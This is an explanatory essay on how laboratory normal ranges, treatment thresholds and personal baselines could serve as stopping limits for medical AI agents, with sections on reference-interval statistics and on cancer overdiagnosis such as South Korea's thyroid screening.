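# Using normal ranges to limit what medical AI agents do

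## What would it mean to hold a medical AI agent to what is normal?

A medical AI agent is an AI system that pursues a health goal over several steps, such as ordering tests, recommending treatment, adjusting doses or monitoring a patient, with some freedom to choose its own actions. Most earlier medical AI had a narrower role. A program that reads chest X-rays, for example, takes in one image and produces one result, and a doctor decides what happens next. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) contrasts this with an agent told to "optimize anticoagulation for this patient", meaning to manage the patient's blood-thinning drugs as well as possible. The agent can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule, using each result to help choose the next step.

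Google's personal health agent is one of the more thoroughly tested examples. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this research prototype, which answers questions about a person's own data, mainly wearable device readings and blood test results. The prototype contains three specialist agents, all running on language models. One writes and runs code to analyse the numbers, one looks up medical knowledge to interpret them, and one coaches the user towards goals. An orchestrator divides each question among the agents, merges their answers and stores the user's goals and earlier findings.

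Three health experts read transcripts of live conversations with 45 users and ranked the system above two simpler designs about two-thirds of the time. In a safety review of health summaries by the medical-knowledge agent, reviewers rated the potential for harm as little or none in 83%, mild in 15% and moderate to severe in 2%. Heydari and colleagues present the system as a wellness prototype, not a diagnostic tool. Their tests measured the quality of conversations, so it remains unknown whether using the system makes anyone healthier.

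Other agents are closer to hospital care. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called MIRA on more than 500 emergency cases in a simulated hospital record, where it could order tests, make diagnoses, prescribe drugs and schedule surgery, choosing from more than 85,000 options. The US health research agency ARPA-H is paying several teams to build agents for heart failure patients, and wants the agents to "autonomously adjust" medications, appointments, diet and exercise. Ardic (2026) reviewed the field and found little evidence from routine care so far.

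### Why an agent might not stop

Ferber and colleagues describe ordinary diagnosis as a loop in which doctors gather information and reason over it "until they feel confident enough" to settle on a working hypothesis and begin treatment. In practice, doctors also stop for reasons that have little to do with the patient's health: the clinic closes, the insurer refuses coverage, or the patient has had enough and goes home. The stopping problem is that an agent instructed to improve someone's health has none of these limits unless somebody builds them in. This problem has three parts.

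A measured health score can almost always go higher. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Google work, includes an example in which a user asks about their biggest problem with sleep. The agent replies that deep sleep makes up about 12.7% of the total, below a recommended 20–25%, and that the user's readiness score averages 48.9 against an "ideal 70-100". It then asks about bedtimes, which is harmless. But an agent whose goal was simply to raise the score would treat 90 as better than 80, though both are in the ideal range, and would always have another supplement, routine or drug to suggest. Anyone with a wearable and an annual blood test has dozens of such numbers, and very few people have the best possible value on all of them.

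Extra tests also look cheap. A sensible rule would be to order a test if G > c, where G is the expected gain to the patient from knowing the result and c is everything the test costs the patient. A textbook result in decision theory holds that free information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. So if the designers set c close to zero, nearly every test with some chance of changing the plan will pass. One more measurement on a blood sample that the nurse has already drawn does cost almost nothing at that moment. The real cost comes later, when a borderline result leads to a repeat test, a scan, some weeks of worry and perhaps a drug with side effects. Patients and doctors are not ideal decision-makers either, and few of them can ignore a result with a warning flag beside it. (MIRA requested more blood tests than the doctors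 who worked the same cases, though only about half of those that the real hospital had run.)

Finally, an agent applies one policy to a great many people. Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary test seriously harms one patient in 500. A doctor who orders it for 1,000 patients a year harms two of them, while a colleague with different habits harms none. An agent that applies the first doctor's habits to a million patients harms 2,000, and no colleague with different habits is there to treat some of them. At least one company hopes to work at a large scale. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports on Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, with doctors reviewing every order in the first phase. Its co-founder foresees the AI also ordering tests and analysing results, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients than they do now. Too much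 caution can do harm at the same scale, because a rule that wrongly withholds a useful test would also apply to a million people.

An agent should stop when the expected harm of its next step outweighs the expected benefit. This rule describes the aim correctly, but it is a weak limit because the agent itself estimates both the harm and the benefit. If it overestimates the benefit of a drug, it will also conclude that the rule permits the drug.

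### Three limits that medicine already has

It would help to have limits that come from somewhere else. Medicine has several, and three look like plausible candidates.

A test's reference range, commonly called the "normal range", is the interval that holds the middle 95% of results in a chosen group of healthy people. Laboratories print it next to the patient's result. The treatment threshold is the test value, or level of risk, at which the expected benefit of treating equals the expected harm. Guideline committees set thresholds for blood pressure, cholesterol and many other measures. The distinction between treatment and enhancement concerns aims instead of numbers. On the usual view, giving a stimulant to a patient with narcolepsy is treatment, while giving it to a healthy student before an exam is enhancement. Philosophers dispute where that boundary lies and whether it exists.

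How an agent uses any of these depends on the role its designers give the limit. A trigger determines when the agent may act at all. A target is the value or range the agent steers the patient towards. A ceiling is a value the agent may not push the patient past, whatever the expected gain. A purpose limit restricts the agent's aims, for example by allowing it to treat disease but not to enhance healthy people.

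The same limit can work badly as a treatment target but well as a requirement before a procedure. Doctors monitor patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, with a clotting measure called the international normalized ratio (INR). An INR of about 1 is normal for someone who does not take the drug, but the usual target for someone who does is between 2 and 3. An agent that steered warfarin patients towards the normal range would undo their treatment and expose them to strokes. It is still sensible to require a normal INR before an operation.

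### A tired 75-year-old

Suppose a 75-year-old woman tells an agent that she is tired all the time. A blood test shows a thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) level of 5.2 mIU/L, above the laboratory's range of 0.4 to 4.0. The pituitary gland releases TSH to stimulate the thyroid, so a high level often means that the thyroid is underactive. Her level of thyroxine, the main hormone the thyroid makes, is within range. Doctors call this combination subclinical hypothyroidism. The standard drug for an underactive thyroid is levothyroxine, a replacement hormone that lowers TSH.

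| Job of the limit | Rule for the agent | What the agent does for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Investigate any TSH above 4.0 | Repeats the test and schedules follow-up |
| Target | Bring TSH to between 0.4 and 4.0 | Starts levothyroxine and raises the dose until TSH drops below 4.0 |
| Ceiling | Never let treatment push TSH below 0.4 | Remains free to treat or not, but must cut the dose if TSH sinks too far |
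| Purpose limit | Treat disease and do not enhance | Must first settle whether a TSH of 5.2 at her age is a disease |

The trigger is the most familiar of these. According to *Age-related reference intervals for thyroid function tests are beneficial in adults*, laboratories already use the range this way, following a TSH result outside it with a thyroxine measurement, a repeat test and then regular follow-up. But the agent's behaviour depends heavily on where the trigger is set. For older people, the French Endocrine Society proposes an upper limit of the patient's age divided by ten, which gives 7.5 at age 75. With that trigger, the agent would leave her thyroid alone and look for other causes of the tiredness, such as poor sleep, anaemia, depression or a drug she already takes.

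Using the same range as a target commits the agent to drug treatment. Her TSH will very probably come down, and the agent can record a success even if she feels no better. There is reason to doubt that she will feel better. *Most elderly patients with subclinical hypothyroidism do not need to be treated* reports that randomised trials of levothyroxine in older patients found no difference in symptoms or quality of life, and argues for waiting and watching. For younger adults whose symptoms persist, *Subclinical Hypothyroidism*, a review from October 2026, allows a trial of the drug for up to about six months, after which the doctor stops it if symptoms have not improved. This is also a stopping rule, and it depends on the patient's symptoms as well as her TSH.

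Levothyroxine lowers TSH, so the ceiling on treatment is the bottom of the normal TSH range. This limit matters because too much of the drug causes an overactive thyroid, and *Research status of subclinical hypothyroidism promoting the development and progression* lists worsening heart failure, arrhythmias and loss of bone density among the risks for older patients. But the ceiling doesn't limit when the agent can start treatment. An agent with no other limit could put every tired 75-year-old on levothyroxine and hold their TSH at 0.5 without breaking this rule.

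Under the purpose limit, the agent's decision depends on whether an intervention is labelled treatment or enhancement. TSH rises with age even in healthy people. If that explains her reading, giving her a hormone in the hope of making her livelier looks like enhancement, and the agent must refuse. If her thyroid is beginning to fail, the same tablet at the same dose is treatment. Such a rule would be especially awkward to apply to Google's prototype, since the 2025 preprint describes the design as "intentionally blurring the lines between consumer wellness and clinical knowledge domains".

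A treatment threshold can also act as a trigger, but for prescribing the drug rather than ordering further tests, and the published thresholds are much higher than the laboratory's limit. *Thyrotropin reference interval in older adults* cites a Chinese guideline that recommends treating older patients from a TSH of 10, and a French one that recommends treatment above 20 and case-by-case judgement from 10 to 20. The woman's reading of 5.2 is well below both. Specialists disagree about whether the range and the threshold should match. *Thyrotropin reference interval in older adults* argues that the range should be consistent with the threshold for further action. Others want a separate decision limit based on the patient's risk of progressing to outright thyroid failure. An agent that uses one number for both purposes must either ignore her thyroid or treat it, while an agent with two can monitor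 her TSH without prescribing the drug.

### The case for using such limits, and the main worry

Normal ranges are attractive as limits because clinicians already work with them every day and patients have seen them on their own test results. They are public, so a developer cannot quietly loosen them to make a product look more useful. They also make breaches easy to check. If a rule forbids prescribing levothyroxine below a TSH of 10 and the agent prescribes it at 5.2, a reviewer can spot the breach in the log without knowing how the model reasons. At least one of the ARPA-H teams, the company Updoc, is building on this idea. It plans to separate the part of its agent that talks to patients from a set of rules written by clinicians, which will check every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out.

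An interval also gives an optimising system a stopping point. If the goal is a readiness score between 70 and 100, a user at 72 already meets it, whereas a goal of the highest possible score would leave another 28 points to gain.

The main worry is that a normal range describes how common a value is among some group of healthy people, while the decision to treat depends on how the patient would do with the drug compared with without it. For example, *Revisiting the TSH range in older adults* reports that the middle 95% of TSH values in 1,626 people aged 65 to 84 ran from 0.49 to 5.56, so a reading of 5.2 was unremarkable. People with mildly raised levels, between 4.23 and 7.0, had no significant excess of any of the age-related conditions in the study. Small brain bleeds and muscle loss were more common at 7.0 and above, but this association doesn't establish whether lowering TSH would have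 prevented either.

A normal range also depends on the comparison group. Laboratories commonly derive their ranges from healthy volunteers who are younger than the patients they usually test, and some of the underlying studies deliberately excluded older people. The 75-year-old's result may be abnormal only compared with people decades younger.

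## How is a normal range made, and what does it leave out?

To make a normal range, a laboratory first has to choose a comparison group. Before the 1960s, laboratories worked in isolation and took their "normal" values from poorly defined groups of people they considered normal. In 1969 Gräsbeck and Saris presented the stricter method behind today's reference ranges, which begins by choosing healthy people according to stated criteria. The word "normal" is still used, and in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, Timbrell (2024) explains that people can misread it as meaning healthy, common, desirable, harmless or bell-shaped.

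### From 120 volunteers to two numbers

The most widely adopted procedure comes from *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a US non-profit. Laboratory staff know the guideline as EP28-A3c, and CLSI reaffirmed it in 2020 without revising it. The full procedure goes roughly as follows.

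1. The laboratory decides who counts as healthy for this test, and uses a questionnaire to exclude people whose illnesses or drugs could affect the result.
2. It decides whether some groups, such as men and women, need separate ranges.
3. It collects at least 120 samples for each group, and handles and measures them as it would patients' samples.
4. It checks for outliers and ranks the remaining results from lowest to highest.
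5. It counts in from each end. The middle 95% of 120 results is 114 of them, with three in each tail, so the limits fall at about the third-lowest and third-highest results.

The figure of 120 comes from the uncertainty in the limits. If a laboratory tests n healthy people, the chance that none of them falls below the true 2.5th percentile is 0.975^n. At n = 120 this is 4.8%, just under the 5% that a 90% confidence interval allows at each end. The confidence interval for the lower limit then runs from the lowest result to the seventh lowest, and the interval for the upper limit runs from the seventh highest to the highest.

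This interval can be wide. Suppose the seven highest TSH results in a sample were 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 4.0, 4.6 and 5.3. The laboratory would print an upper limit of 4.0, but the true limit could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.3. The tired 75-year-old's reading of 5.2 falls within that interval, even before anyone considers her age.

CLSI acknowledges that few laboratories, or even manufacturers, carry out such studies, and that some ranges for electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium, rest on decades-old studies that used different methods and populations. It advises laboratories to borrow a range and check it on as few as 20 healthy people. The laboratory accepts the range if no more than two people fall outside it, repeats the check if three or four do, and rejects the range if five or more do. This check is weak, because a range that wrongly excluded 15% of the local healthy population,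 three times the intended share, would still pass the first time about 40% of the time.

A volunteer's health is also hard to establish. People with prediabetes often feel perfectly well, and the World Health Organization and the American Diabetes Association use different cut-offs for it. Volunteers with an undetected disease can widen the range, so that later patients with the same disease look normal.

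### One healthy person in twenty

About 5% of healthy people fall outside any range made this way, because the method sets the range to exclude them. If a healthy person has n independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its range is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false flag | Average number of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1 |
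| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The row for 16 tests describes a common situation, because a full blood count, which doctors order routinely, often includes 16 or more (Bennett Institute, *OpenPathology*, 2019). Real patients have more flags than the formula predicts, because some of them are ill. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, 64% of 1,163 primary care patients had at least one abnormal result from an average of about ten tests.

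Blood test results tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance that a healthy person has at least one false flag. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated pairs of iron tests in healthy people. About 9.5% of people had at least one false flag when the correlation was 0.3, and about 7.8% did when it was 0.8, compared with 9.75% for independent tests. But correlation doesn't change the average number of flags. If 20 tests were perfectly correlated, one healthy person in 20 would have 20 flags and everyone else would have none, which still averages one flag per person.

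For an agent that reads many signals daily, the average number of false flags matters most. Suppose it compares 20 signals a day with ranges that each hold 95% of healthy readings. Over 7,300 comparisons a year, a healthy user would get about 365 false flags on average, though some users would get far more than others. Requiring an abnormal reading on two days running would filter out many random blips, but someone whose healthy resting heart rate is always just above the limit would still get a flag every day.

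Kutsal Mergen and Karahan recommend judging the tests jointly. They prefer the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a person's whole set of results lies from the healthy average, allowing for how the tests vary together. This method keeps the share of healthy people who are flagged at about 5%, and it can also detect an unusual combination of results that are each within range. However, it gives less weight to a single abnormal result. With 20 independent tests, if the other 19 show ordinary scatter, one result has to lie about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean to cross the joint limit, compared with 1.96 when judged on its own. An agent that relied on the joint limit alone could miss a dangerous potassium level among 19 unremarkable results.

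Another option is to widen the range. Timbrell cites a proposal by Jørgensen and colleagues to use the 99.9th percentile, which would cut the chance of at least one false flag in ten tests from 40% to 1%. But more ill people would also fall inside the range, and 120 volunteers are far too few to estimate such an extreme percentile.

Retesting doesn't solve the problem either. A lower result tends to follow an unusually high one even if nothing has changed, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An agent that recommends a supplement after every high reading and then retests will usually record an improvement.

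### The limits move

A normal range is specific to a method of measurement. Timbrell describes a comparison of five manufacturers' assays for ferritin, a protein that reflects the body's iron stores. At the levels where doctors make decisions, the Beckman and Roche results differed by 31% to 57%. A patient who changes hospitals could therefore seem to have gained or lost a large share of their iron when only the assay has changed. An agent that merges records from several laboratories has to keep each result with its method and range.

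Even a manufacturer's limits may not match those found by testing healthy people. Lee and colleagues, whom Timbrell also cites, tested healthy volunteers on an Abbott analyser and compared the limits they calculated with those in the manufacturer's documents. For 13 immunoassays, 47% of the upper limits and 85% of the lower limits differed by more than 10%.

Sex hormones affect haemoglobin and creatinine, so laboratories usually print separate ranges for men and women. They rarely do this for albumin, although sex hormones affect it too. Pregnancy lowers haemoglobin and albumin because the volume of plasma increases and dilutes the blood, but ranges for each trimester exist only for some tests. Age can matter just as much. The upper limit for TSH was 4.0 in the earlier example, but it is 5.56 among people aged 65 to 84.

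Ancestry is harder to handle. Timbrell reports that when Rappoport and colleagues compared 50 common tests across self-identified racial and ethnic groups, results differed for more than half, and only one test already had separate ranges. Adjusting for ancestry can also hide disease. Equations for estimating kidney filtration used to include a correction for Black patients, and one widely used version multiplied their result by 1.159. This raised an estimate of 55 mL/min/1.73 m², which is below the cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease, to 64. New guidelines dropped the correction in 2021.

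Sometimes a specific trait is more informative than a broad label. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months, systematically underestimates past glucose in African American patients with the sickle cell trait, according to Manrai, in *In the Era of Precision Medicine and Big Data, Who Is Normal?*

Using more groups also requires more volunteers. Dividing a range by two sexes, five age bands and four ancestry groups makes 40 groups. With 120 people in each, a laboratory would have to find 4,800 healthy volunteers for a single test.

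### Changing a lot while staying "normal"

Even a normal range drawn from a perfectly matched group leaves out where a particular patient's results usually fall. One person's results vary from week to week around a fairly stable level, their setpoint, and healthy people have different setpoints. Laboratories express variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. CVi is the variation within a person, CVg is the variation between people, and CVa is the imprecision of the measurement.

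The index of individuality, √(CVa² + CVi²) / CVg, compares analytical variation (CVa) and variation within a person (CVi) with variation between people (CVg). When the index is low, each person's results span only a small part of the population range, so a change that is large for that person can still fall within it. Timbrell gives the usual rule of thumb that the population range works well when the index is above 1.4, and that below 0.6 it is better to compare a patient with their own earlier results.

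In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar ratio from nearly 2 billion results in Israel, the United States and South Korea. The ratio was about 0.2 to 0.6 for the number of red cells, their size and their haemoglobin content, and about 0.7 to 1.2 for potassium, glucose, sodium and calcium, so it was below 1.4 for all seven tests.

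The reference change value gives the smallest difference between two results that probably reflects more than ordinary variation:

RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

The formula includes √2 because both results carry random error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose a man has regular tests for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and that CVi is 5% and CVa is 2% (round figures for illustration). Then √(2² + 5²) is about 5.4%, and the reference change value is about 15%.

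If a man's creatinine rises from 0.8 to 1.2 mg/dL and his laboratory's normal range is 0.7 to 1.3, the laboratory flags neither result. But the rise is 50%, more than three times the reference change value, and because creatinine is roughly inversely proportional to filtration, he may have lost about a third of his kidney function. If another man's creatinine rises from 1.28 to 1.34, the laboratory flags the second result, although a 5% change is well within ordinary variation.

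An agent should also compare new results with a longer-term baseline, because applying this rule only to consecutive results misses a slow decline. A rise of 5% a year never reaches 15% in one step, but it adds up to 48% after eight years.

### Is a personal baseline a better limit?

The natural next step is to give each patient a range of their own, as anti-doping authorities already do with athletes' blood. Coskun (2024), in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, sets out a standard formula:

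personal range = setpoint ± k × √((n + 1)/n) × √(SDi² + SDa²)

Here n is the number of past results, SDi and SDa are the standard deviations of within-person and measurement variation, and k depends on n. The value of k falls from 2.78 with five results to about 1.96 with more than 30. The past results have to come from a period when the patient's health was steady.

The best-known evidence for personal ranges is a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Brody Foy, a mathematician at the University of Washington, and colleagues. Foy describes the work in *Redefining Normal* (American Scientist, 2025). The team used 20 years of routine blood counts to estimate setpoints for more than 50,000 patients, and found that personal ranges were about a third as wide as population ranges. The usual range for white blood cells is 4 to 11 billion per litre, but one patient might stay between 4.5 and 7, and another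 between 7.5 and 10. *Personalized Blood Count Could Lead to Early Intervention for Common Diseases*, from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that a healthy patient's setpoints could be distinguished from those of 98% of other healthy adults. Comparing new results with setpoints also improved the diagnosis of iron deficiency, chronic kidney disease and an underactive thyroid.

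Shah and colleagues tested personal ranges on more patients, and their findings were much less encouraging. They used Foy's method, which sets the range at two standard deviations either side of the mean of a patient's main cluster of past results. Among 1.45 million Israeli outpatients, 47% of results counted as abnormal with personal ranges, compared with 30% with population ranges. In US intensive care, the figures were 68% and 50%. In the Israeli data, having a result outside the personal range had almost no association with later death.

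But the comparison was somewhat unfair to personal ranges. Shah and colleagues counted every result outside the population range as abnormal under all the methods, so a personal range could add flags but never remove one. Their personal ranges were also too narrow for patients with few results. By Coskun's formula, someone with five past results needs a range of about three standard deviations each way. With only two standard deviations each way, a new result from a steady patient would fall outside the range about 14% of the time.

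NORMA, an alternative way to set a patient's normal range, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers trained it on 3.4 million sequences of blood results to predict a patient's next value. To produce a range, they give it the patient's history and specify that the next result will be normal by population standards. The middle 95% of the prediction becomes the patient's range. Because every prediction includes this assumption, the range stops narrowing around the patient's own results after about 30 of them.

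NORMA marked 39% of the Israeli results as abnormal. Among patients whose results were normal by the population range but abnormal by NORMA, 30% died during up to ten years of follow-up. The figure was 24% when personal ranges were used instead of NORMA, so NORMA's extra flags were more informative. Overall, though, NORMA predicted deaths no better than the population range did. Its concordance, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.752, against 0.758 for the population range. The study used old records, so nobody knows yet whether patients would benefit from the earlier warnings.

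A purely personal baseline can harm someone who has always been ill. Suppose a woman has had untreated iron deficiency since her teens, and her haemoglobin has stayed near 10.5 g/dL, when the usual lower limit for women is about 12. Her personal range might run from 9.8 to 11.2. An agent that investigates only when results leave this range would never investigate her deficiency, and one that tries to keep her within it would cut back her iron tablets as soon as they began to work. Coskun recognises that hidden illness can shift a personal range, and suggests using population data to guard against extreme ranges.

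Foy's results also suggest that a stable value isn't necessarily safe. Patients with high white-cell setpoints were nearly twice as likely to die as similar patients with low ones, although each patient was at their own usual level.

A personal baseline is therefore most useful as an additional reason to flag a result. A result inside the population range deserves another look if it is far from the patient's baseline, but a result outside the range should be flagged even if it matches the baseline. So healthy people whose usual values fall outside the range will keep getting flags until a doctor establishes that the value is harmless and records this where the agent can find it.

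### Common is not the same as healthy

A decision limit, unlike a reference limit, is a value that studies of patients have tied to a diagnosis, a risk or a choice of treatment. The treatment threshold is one example. The two limits can be far apart. The upper reference limit for fasting glucose is usually about 100 mg/dL, while the American Diabetes Association's cut-off for diagnosing diabetes is 126. An agent that treated everyone above 100 as diabetic would misdiagnose many people.

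HbA1c seems to have a decision limit inside its reference range, which Coskun states never happens. Timbrell gives the range as 20 to 42 mmol/mol but classes people between 40 and 46 as at increased risk of diabetes, so a patient at 41 is both "normal" and at increased risk. CLSI notes that decision limits set by national or international consensus have replaced reference ranges for HbA1c and cholesterol. Many apparently healthy adults have cholesterol levels high enough to raise their risk of heart disease, and a range built from their results would include those levels.

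The normal range for uric acid, a waste product that can form crystals in the joints, has the same problem. *Indirect determination of biochemistry reference intervals using outpatient data* describes ranges that a laboratory at Vall d'Hebron, a hospital in Barcelona, calculated from stored patient results, which is cheaper than recruiting volunteers. The upper limit for uric acid was above the concentration at which it stops dissolving, and above levels that other studies have linked to faster worsening of kidney disease. An agent that used this range as a target could stop treatment too early.

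Unusual values can also be harmless. People with Gilbert's syndrome, an inherited trait, often have bilirubin above the reference range throughout their lives. The syndrome needs no treatment, and an agent that tried to lower their bilirubin would expose them to side effects without benefit.

A result can be normal because two diseases offset each other. Liver failure lowers urea in the blood, while kidney failure raises it. Timbrell warns that a normal urea level in a patient with liver failure needs further investigation, because the kidneys may be failing too. An agent that stopped testing because the result was normal would miss the kidney failure.

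## What happens when medicine acts on every abnormality it finds?

Doctors can leave the raised bilirubin of Gilbert's syndrome alone because they know it is harmless. With many other abnormalities, including a lot of small cancers, they can't tell which ones will cause harm, so they usually treat them all. Some of the patients they treat are overdiagnosed, meaning that a doctor correctly detected a condition that would never have harmed them.

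An overdiagnosed patient has the disease, but the diagnosis is useless because the tumour would never have grown or the patient would have died of something else first. Overdiagnosis is easy to confuse with a false positive, where a test suggests a disease that further tests rule out, or a misdiagnosis, where the doctor names the wrong disease. *Screening and overdiagnosis* applies this definition of overdiagnosis to cancers found by screening, and counts a patient who dies of another cause as overdiagnosed only if the death comes before the cancer would have caused symptoms. Finding the same tumour could therefore be overdiagnosis in a patient of 85 but save the life of a patient of 50.

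Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, calls this "the core of the problem", since a doctor can never say that a particular patient was overdiagnosed. The patient can't tell either, and will probably credit the treatment with a cure. An agent that learned from its own records would have the same difficulty, because overdiagnosed patients don't die of the disease and would appear among its best results.

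### From a harmless lump to an operation

Overdiagnosis requires harmless disease and a test sensitive enough to find it. Such disease is common in the thyroid, where pathologists often find small, unnoticed cancers in people who died of other causes. An ultrasound scan can detect thyroid lumps far too small to feel. Each finding then gives a doctor a reason for the next step, leading to a series of scans, biopsies and operations.

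Applied Radiology's *Study Finds 1 in 13 Thyroid Ultrasounds Unnecessary, Raising Overdiagnosis Concerns* (2025) describes such a cascade among more than 11,000 patients having their first thyroid ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. Researchers judged 7.6% of the scans (roughly 840) inappropriate under clinical guidelines. Of these, 23% found a nodule, 10% (about 84) led to a biopsy and 2% (about 17) led to the removal of part of the thyroid. About 2% also led to a cancer diagnosis, and nobody knows how many of those cancers would have caused harm.

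Scans ordered without a recent in-person visit were more likely to be inappropriate, and some inappropriate orders began with a patient's request through an online portal. An agent that suggests thyroid ultrasounds to people who message it about tiredness would also be responding to a patient's message without an in-person visit.

Harm can begin before any operation. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* lists anxiety, stigma and trouble getting insurance among the effects of the diagnosis itself. Doctors can sometimes monitor a small tumour with repeated tests instead of removing it, but monitoring also causes worry and often leads to treatment anyway.

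### Why early detection looks better than it is

Survival statistics make overdiagnosis look like success. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. If doctors diagnose it at 67, he survives for three years. If a scan finds it at 63 and the treatment does nothing, he still dies at 70, but he counts as a five-year survivor. Statisticians call this lead-time bias.

Length bias arises because screening is more likely to find slow-growing tumours than fast-growing ones. Suppose that equal numbers of fast and slow tumours arise each year, and that a scan can detect the fast ones for one year before symptoms and the slow ones for eight. A single round of scans will find eight slow tumours for every fast one. The patients whose tumours are found this way will do better than average even if nobody treats them. Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, because a tumour that never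 causes symptoms remains detectable until the patient dies.

Diagnosing harmless cancers can greatly raise the survival rate without preventing any deaths. If 100 people have a cancer and 50 die of it within five years, five-year survival is 50%. If screening finds harmless cancers in another 100 people, survival rises to 75%, with the same 50 deaths. To avoid such distortions, researchers can randomise people to screening or no screening, then count deaths from the disease in each whole group, including people who were never diagnosed.

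### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover the thyroid, but ultrasound was cheap and clinics could easily add a neck scan to a check-up. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* reports that people who had breast screening were also more likely to have had thyroid screening. H. Gilbert Welch, a US physician who studies overdiagnosis, told The ASCO Post that the scans also made money afterwards, "because you find a lot of nodules and get a lot of biopsies".

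In South Korea, thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012, according to *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, which used the national cancer registry. Ahn, Kim and Welch brought the problem to international attention in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), which reported that the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while mortality had stayed stable. Thyroid cancer killed about 0.5 people per 100,000 a year. Even if screening had prevented as many deaths as still occurred, there would have been more than 100 extra diagnoses for each death prevented.

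Most of those patients had surgery. Ahn and colleagues, quoted in Lumley's *What overdiagnosis looks like* (2014), report that most patients need thyroid hormone for life. They also report that among more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, in which damage to nearby glands disrupts the body's control of calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016) reports that the economic burden of the disease rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010.

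*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* offers good evidence that detection drove most of the rise in thyroid cancer in Korea. Richer Koreans had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, but lower mortality from the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers used as a comparison, richer people had less disease and fewer deaths. Thyroid cancer incidence then fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015, which would be extraordinary for a real epidemic. Mortality barely changed during the rise or the fall. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, considers obesity and environmental exposures as possible contributors to a real increase in thyroid cancer.

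The fall began two years before the public debate of 2014, so the debate can't have started it, though it may have sped it up. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* followed 434,228 patients and found that their mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. The study doesn't establish why. Doctors may have begun to miss dangerous tumours. Part of the rise could also be arithmetic, since a group of patients with fewer harmless cancers has a higher death rate even if the number of deaths stays the same.

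### How many cancers are overdiagnosed?

Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that a rise in diagnoses isn't enough to establish overdiagnosis. Researchers also need to know what benefits and harms the diagnoses produced. They usually estimate overdiagnosis by comparing the number of cancers diagnosed in screened and unscreened groups. Screening brings some diagnoses forward, so the screened group starts with more diagnosed cancers. If the unscreened group never catches up, the remaining excess is the estimate of overdiagnosis.

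Most of the disagreement about breast cancer overdiagnosis comes from how it is calculated. Suppose that after long follow-up there are 500 cancers among 10,000 screened women, 250 of them found by screening, and 450 among 10,000 similar unscreened women. The excess of 50 is 10% of all cancers in the screened group, or 20% of those found by screening. If the researchers had stopped counting on the day screening ended, the excess might have been 100, because some of the unscreened women's cancers would not yet have been found, and both percentages would have been much higher. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* lists these choices, as well as whether to include ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts that may never spread.

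Published estimates of breast cancer overdiagnosis vary widely. Jørgensen and colleagues at the Nordic Cochrane Centre concluded that one-third of the tumours found by screening were overdiagnosed (AuntMinnie, 2017). Ryser and colleagues modelled US data and estimated 15.4%, rising from 11.5% at a first screen at age 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74, as one would expect if older women are more likely to die of something else first. Ryser told AuntMinnie, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*, that the most prominent US estimates "were inflated". For thyroid cancer, even the cautious estimates are high. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* cites estimates that almost half of cases in men and more than 80% in women are overdiagnosed in regions with well-funded health care.

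A campaign against overdiagnosis can go too far. An independent panel estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from age 50 prevents 43 breast cancer deaths, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* (2012). The panel considered overdiagnosis a serious concern but judged the programme worthwhile. Missed and mistaken diagnoses also cause serious harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States.

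### What AI finds in mammograms

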